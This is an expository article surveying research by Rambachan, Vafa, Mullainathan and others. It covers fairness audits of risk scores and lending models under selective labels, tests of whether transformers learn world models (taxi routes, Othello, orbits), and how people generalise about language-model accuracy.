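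Coston and colleagues used the method to audit COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, with data from Broward County, Florida. They lacked most of the information COMPAS uses, so their alternatives were simple formulas based on age and the number of earlier offences. They kept those whose average error was at most 1 percent larger than COMPAS's. The table gives the average predicted risk of Black defendants minus that of white defendants, on a scale from 0 to 1.

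| Defendants compared | Smallest gap among good models | Largest gap among good models | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.060 | 0.120 | 0.194 |
| Those who reoffended | 0.049 | 0.125 | 0.156 |
| Those who did not | 0.044 | 0.117 | 0.174 |

COMPAS has a larger gap than any alternative in all three rows, so its accuracy doesn't require a gap that large. But even the best alternatives gave Black defendants higher scores than white defendants with the same outcome. Coston and colleagues suggest that it may be impossible to remove these gaps without losing accuracy. That conclusion applies only to the models they searched, and a model with more than two inputs might do better. Their data also leave out people who remained in jail, so selective labels could affect every number in the table.

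Coston and colleagues addressed selective labels in a second application, which used 7,414 requests for personal loans from Commonwealth Bank of Australia. About 45 percent of the applicants received a loan, and 2 percent of those defaulted within five months. The researchers assume that applicants with the same records are equally likely to default whether or not they receive a loan, which lets them use the funded applicants to predict defaults for all applicants.

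To check the method, the researchers needed to know which of all the applicants would have defaulted, so they replaced the real loans and defaults with simulated ones. Models that used predictions for all applicants reduced the gap between applicants from disadvantaged areas and other applicants, with about the same accuracy. Testing the models only on people who had received loans made the gaps look smaller than they were. The simulation assumed that funded and unfunded applicants with the same records were equally likely to default, so it couldn't show how the method performs when that assumption is wrong.

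### When the lender's data are missing something

Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, drop the assumption. They let unfunded applicants be riskier than funded ones with the same records, up to a limit that the researcher chooses. If unfunded applicants are at most K times as likely to default, then for each kind of applicant

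highest possible risk = risk among the funded × [1 + share unfunded × (K − 1)].

A cautious bank could use this figure as its credit score, but that would penalize the kinds of people it has rarely lent to. Suppose two kinds of applicant both default 2 percent of the time when they get a loan, and the bank has funded 90 percent of one kind and 10 percent of the other. With K = 2, the cautious scores are 2.2 and 3.8 percent. The second kind looks much riskier only because the bank knows less about them. Lending to more of them would narrow the range.

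Rambachan and colleagues applied the method to 372,346 loan applications to the same Australian bank, which funded about a third of them. They compared an ordinary score, trained only on funded applicants, with a cautious one that set K at 2. If the bank funded the third of applicants with the lowest scores, switching between the two scores would change the decision on 10 percent of applications.

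They also tested whether an ordinary score is less accurate for poorer applicants. Among people who received loans, its average squared error was 0.169 for those with below-median incomes, 24 percent higher than the 0.136 for the rest. The ranges for the two groups don't overlap until K reaches 1.69. So anyone who thinks the score might be equally accurate for both groups has to believe that unfunded applicants could be at least 1.69 times as likely to default as funded ones with the same records. Nobody can tell from the data whether they are, but a bank's lending staff may have a view.

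This result calls for caution because the errors are surprisingly large. If 2 percent of borrowers default, giving everyone a score of 2 percent produces an average squared error of only about 0.02. The score may therefore be far from a realistic one, unless the test sample had many more defaults than the full data. The gap between income groups also depends on the measure. Rambachan and colleagues found almost no gap in how often the score ranks a defaulter as riskier than someone who repays.

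Throughout the application, they also assume that unfunded applicants are never safer on average than funded ones with the same records. This assumption is reasonable for applicants the bank rejected. But others turned the bank down, perhaps because a competitor offered a better loan, and they may well have been safer. The method can allow for this by using a lower limit below 1, which would widen the ranges.

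### Returns to algorithms when people stay in charge

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms* (2024), Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan calculated the return on public spending on algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education, as the ratio of the benefits to the net cost to the government. In all four areas the ratio was infinite, meaning the algorithm produced benefits and paid for itself. They call for much more work on developing and testing such algorithms, but don't conclude that governments should necessarily adopt them widely.

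Returns like these depend on what people do with an algorithm's advice. Rambachan and Ludwig assume in their simulation that judges always follow it, and they call this a thought exercise because judges would still make the final decision. Kentucky made risk scores a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011, but Megan Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that releases rose only slightly and that the effect faded as judges went back to their old habits.

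Results from education are mixed too. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, Rossman and colleagues (2023) found that an advising programme based on student data raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. Perdomo and colleagues (2023) studied a system that warns Wisconsin schools which pupils may drop out, and found that it had little or no effect on pupils' outcomes.

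A judge who overrules an algorithm may be using facts it lacks or repeating old mistakes. The New York results suggest that overruling would do more good in the middle bands than at the extremes, if judges kept deciding as they did before. Rambachan is studying the general problem with Nikhil Agarwal, Simon Hodson and Yucheng Shang in a project called "Can Humans Add Value Even When Algorithms Outperform Them?" Humans can in principle add value, because an algorithm that is better on average may still be wrong in cases where a person is right.

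He has another project, with Jason Baron, Will Dobbie, Richard Lombardo and Joseph Ryan, on human decisions and machine predictions in systems with several stages. Selective labels can be harder to handle there, because each decision determines which cases reach the next one. Rambachan listed both projects as work in progress in May 2026.

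## Experiments on AI models and the people who use them

A person can usefully overrule an algorithm only if she has some idea of where it goes wrong. That is hard to know for a large AI model, because correct answers alone don't show whether it has learned the rules behind them. Rambachan, Vafa and Mullainathan have studied this problem in three papers. Two test what models have learned, and the third tests what people conclude about a model from one of its answers.

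### Why legal moves prove little

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) ask whether a model trained to predict the next item in a sequence has learned the world model, meaning the states and rules that generate the data. In a board game, the states are the positions, and the rules determine which moves lead from one position to another. Researchers had often tested game-playing models by checking whether the next move they predicted was legal.

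A variant of Connect-4 shows how this test can mislead. Players drop discs into seven columns until all the columns are full, so a move is illegal only if its column is full. If each column can hold 1,000 discs, no column is full in (1000/1001)⁷, or 99.3 percent, of possible positions, and any move is legal in those positions. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random therefore scores above 99 percent without having learned anything.

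Two positions can allow the same next move, and even the same next hundred moves, before any difference between them shows. Vafa and colleagues therefore look at longer continuations, in two ways:

- Sequence compression takes two histories that lead to the same state, such as two orders of play that reach the same board. The model should allow exactly the same continuations after both.
- Sequence distinction takes two histories that lead to different states. The model should allow some continuations after one that it rules out after the other. Precision is the share of the differences in the model's output that are real, and recall is the share of the real differences that appear in its output.

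In the main tests, a model "allows" a continuation if it gives every step a probability above 1 percent. A pair of histories fails the compression test if the model allows even one of 30 sampled continuations after the first history but not after the second.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

The main experiment used transformers, the neural network design behind most current language models, to give directions in Manhattan. The training data contained only starting points, destinations and lists of turns such as "north" or "south-west", with no map. The researchers trained one model on the shortest routes between the endpoints of real taxi rides, one on routes that were shortest after they added imaginary traffic, and one on random walks around the borough's 4,580 intersections. To create detours, they replaced some of each model's moves with other legal moves chosen at random.

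| | Shortest routes | Shortest routes with traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal next turns | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |
| Compression precision | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, no detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 1% of moves replaced | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 75% of moves replaced | 0% | 0% | 74% |

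The usual test doesn't distinguish the three models, but the new measures identify the one that handles detours. The random-walks model still produced valid routes 97 percent of the time when the researchers replaced half its moves, so MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024) was wrong to report that detours made all the navigation models fail. The article also quotes Vafa as saying that closing 1 percent of streets cuts accuracy to 67 percent. That figure matches only the model trained on shortest routes, and the experiment changed moves rather than closing streets.

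When Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by the random-walks model's routes, even that map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. For comparison, they drew a map from correct routes with random mistakes added at the model's error rate. That map was much closer to the real Manhattan, so they concluded that the model's mistakes were more than occasional slips.

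Training data made the same difference in Othello. A model trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression, against 0.98 for one trained on synthetic games. When the researchers replaced 10 percent of moves at random, the championship model finished 5 percent of games without an illegal move, and the synthetic-game model finished 97 percent. Vafa's explanation is that random players make the bad moves that champions avoid, so their games include more of the moves the rules permit.

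### Does the taxi model have a map after all?

The compression test is strict. If each of the 30 continuations had an independent 2.3 percent chance of failing, a model would fail half of all pairs, as the random-walks model did. The result also depends on the 1 percent cut-off. When Vafa and colleagues lowered it to 0.01 percent, that model's compression score rose to 0.79 while its distinction scores stayed close to perfect. At one in a million, compression reached 0.99 but distinction recall fell to 0.11. They are right that no cut-off gives a perfect score on every measure, but 0.79 is well above the headline figure. The two models trained on shortest routes have distinction scores below 0.5 at every cut-off.

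Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a faithful map inside the random-walks model. For 99.6 percent of intersections, they could read the taxi's current position from the model's internal activity with at least 90 percent accuracy. The model also uses this map to choose turns. When they edited the activity to "move" the taxi to another intersection, the model's next turn suited the new location more often than not for 94 percent of the intersections they tested.

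The model makes illegal turns because it stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns. When the signal for the true position weakens, the pattern for another intersection can take over, and the model proposes a turn that would be legal there. This happens mostly late in a route that is still far from its destination, a situation that is rare in training. In the compression test, Beckmann and colleagues checked 146 pairs of histories and found that the model had placed the taxi correctly at the end of both histories in every pair, including the 94 that failed, and that the errors came further along. Strengthening the signal for the correct position raised the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69.

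At least for the random-walks model, this overturns the inference that incoherent routes mean an incoherent internal map. The scores still stand, because Vafa and colleagues define recovery of a world model by what a model outputs, and this one does output illegal turns. Their original verdict on the other two models holds up well, since Beckmann and colleagues could read positions from those models with the same accuracy for only 13 and 17 percent of intersections.

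Changes to training help somewhat. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) train a transformer to predict its own next internal state as well as the next item in the sequence. Beckmann and colleagues compared two smaller models trained on random walks and found that this method raised compression from 0.52 to 0.56. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that predicting several turns at once improves compression, and that a further addition improves the handling of detours.

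### Planets and the inductive bias probe

A foundation model is trained on broad data and then adapted to other tasks, so its performance on the original task is only part of what matters. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examines how such a model learns a new task. The model has to extrapolate from a few examples, and the kind of function it tends to learn is its inductive bias. A model that has learned Newton's physics should tend to learn functions of the planets' masses, positions and velocities.

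Their inductive bias probe uses many small, made-up tasks whose answers depend only on the state. In Othello, the researchers randomly assign each board a label of 0 or 1, so two games that reach the same board get the same label. They fine-tune a copy of the model, or train it further, on 100 labelled examples and then record the labels it gives to other games. After 100 such rounds, they calculate how consistently the model gives the same label to games in the same state, and how well it separates games in different states. Both measures are needed because a model that gave every game the same label would score perfectly on the first.

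In the planetary experiment, the made-up answers are numbers instead of labels. The researchers trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted positions in new systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. But after fine-tuning, it gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

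They then fine-tuned it to predict the force between a planet and its sun, which Newton's law makes proportional to

m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. Software that searches for simple formulas summarised the model's predictions in five samples of solar systems, and it found five different laws, all wrong. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), and three of the five left out distance altogether. The formula search itself works, because it recovered Newton's law every time from the predictions of a simple method that had the true masses and positions. But that method started with quantities that the transformer had to work out for itself.

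When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned Othello models to reconstruct the board, the result was often wrong but allowed the same legal moves as the true board. The probe also showed that the models tend to treat boards with the same legal moves alike. Grouping boards this way is enough for predicting a legal move but less useful for answering other questions about the board. Beckmann and colleagues found similar grouping in the taxi model and consider it an advantage, because confusing two intersections with the same legal turns does no immediate harm.

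Training on Othello was still useful. A transformer that had first learned to predict moves could later identify which player had more tiles 96 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for one that started from scratch. It had evidently learned a lot about the board, even though it scored no better on the probe than the untrained model.

### Can a transformer learn Newton's law?

It can at least learn to represent the force in a simplified setting. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute the orbit model's failure partly to how positions were encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and assigned each bin an arbitrary code, so at the start of training the codes for neighbouring positions were no more alike than those for distant ones. After training, the codes matched the true coordinates only roughly, with an R² of 0.86,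 which makes it hard for the model to compute a force that depends on distance.

Liu and colleagues gave their transformers the coordinates as plain numbers and added noise during training to keep small errors from compounding. What the models learned then depended on how much of the orbit they could see. When they saw 100 positions, their internal activity encoded the shape of the ellipse with an R² of 0.998 and the force with an R² of about 0.9. When they saw only the last two positions, the R² was 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse.

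Physics explains the switch. For a short time step,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²,

so a model that sees only two positions has to work out the acceleration, which gravity determines. A model with a long history can fit an ellipse, as Kepler did, and continue the curve.

This is good evidence that the transformer design doesn't prevent a model from learning Newtonian physics. It is weaker evidence that a transformer would find Newton's law unaided, because the researchers chose a two-position window knowing what kind of law they wanted. Models with longer histories predicted orbits more accurately, so training for accuracy alone would favour Keplerian models. The simulations were also easier than the original ones, with a single time step and the same central mass for every orbit.

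Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that fine-tuning is a poor probe because it changes the model and can destroy the knowledge the researcher is looking for. When they repeated the orbit experiment without changing the trained model, a simple linear formula fitted to its internal activity recovered the inverse-square pattern. During fine-tuning, the model discarded quantities that vary along an orbit, such as speed and distance, and relied on constants such as mass. That could explain why most of the false laws leave out distance.

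Vafa and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They point out that many quantities may be readable from a model's internal activity, and that reading one doesn't show that the model uses it. The method of Internò and colleagues seems the better guide to what the orbit model had learned before anyone adapted it. But anyone who plans to fine-tune a model for a new task will face the failure that the probe found, whatever its cause.

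### Tests on language models

The taxi, Othello and orbit models are small by current standards and were trained from scratch on a single kind of data. They are therefore weak evidence about large language models, whose training text covers physics and many other subjects. Rambachan and his co-authors also ran two modest tests on language models.

In the first, part of the 2024 study, eight models received clues about where three people sit in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues settled the arrangement. The researchers also gave the models two different sets of clues that left the same arrangements open, and asked whether further statements were possible. GPT-4 treated the two sets consistently in only 21 percent of cases. The largest version of Qwen 1.5 had the best score, 53 percent, according to the table of results, but the paper's text says that no model exceeded 40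 percent. A summary by MIT's department of electrical engineering and computer science says the research covers "even the best-performing large language models", which is a broad claim to base on one small puzzle.

The second test, from 2025, used OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, the models received 450 positions of a planet, with the size of the force given for ten positions, and had to predict the remaining forces. Most of the predictions were poor and implied false laws. But the prompt didn't label the numbers as forces. A model that had learned Newton's law well could still fail to apply it here, so the test shows more about whether models can identify a law in unlabelled data than about whether they have learned it.

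These scores are out of date because much stronger models have replaced all the ones tested. Rambachan told MIT in 2024 that coherent world models matter "if we want to use these techniques to make new discoveries". AI models have since proved new results in mathematics. Those results neither replicate nor refute the tests' findings, because mathematicians state their rules in advance and can check a proof step by step, whereas the tests measure whether a model has inferred unstated rules from data.

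### What people expect of a language model

Researchers can check a language model's output against hand-labelled data, but most users generalise from a few answers. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) use the term "human generalization function" for how people infer from one answer whether a person or model will get a related question right.

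A better model can do worse in use if these inferences about it are wrong. Suppose model A can do only arithmetic, while model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is easier. B is at least as good as A on every question. But a user who has seen B solve a hard problem may trust it with all three subjects, and if she asks the same number of questions on each, a third of the answers will be wrong. A's user asks only arithmetic questions and gets no wrong answers.

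To measure how people generalise, the researchers collected 18,972 judgments on questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law to logical reasoning. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions led to no revision, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that seemed likely to change people's minds. The researchers then trained BERT, a small, older language model, to predict when people would revise. Given one pair that changed people's minds and one that didn't, BERT could tell which was which about 81 percent of the time. It also predicted that wrong answers would change people's minds more often than right ones.

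With BERT standing in for people, the researchers scored eight language models on how well confidence matched performance. If b is a person's confidence that the model will be right, an answer earns

b if it is right, and α × (1 − b) if it is wrong,

and the researchers divide the total by the highest score possible. A larger α means that errors cost more. At α = 1, which suits a user who relies on the model whenever she thinks it more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 came first with 0.569, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, came last with 0.466. At α = 99, for a user who wants to be 99 percent sure, GPT-4 came last with 0.379 and Alpaca first with 0.392.

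The reversal happens because at α = 99 nearly all the weight falls on wrong answers, so the score mostly reflects how confident people were about questions the model got wrong. They were slightly more confident about the ones GPT-4 got wrong. In MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024), Rambachan said that people's inferences break down because "these language models don't actually show patterns of expertise like people would". In one of the paper's examples, a model worked out an economic quantity correctly and then failed at basic arithmetic.

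The evidence that larger models do worse when mistakes matter more is weak, though. The top and bottom models' scores differ by 0.013 on 500 sampled pairs of questions, which could easily be chance. Dividing by the highest possible score also removes most of the credit GPT-4 would get for making fewer errors, so a cautious user might still get fewer bad answers from GPT-4 than from Alpaca. The evidence that people generalise in predictable ways is much stronger, because the researchers tested their predictions on new judgments.

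Participants judged unnamed, hypothetical models and saw only one answer at a time, whereas a regular user of one model sees hundreds. Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago who did not work on the study, told MIT that people who misjudge where models are accurate will run into more mistakes and may stop using the models. Rambachan suggested that people may get better at predicting language models by using them more.
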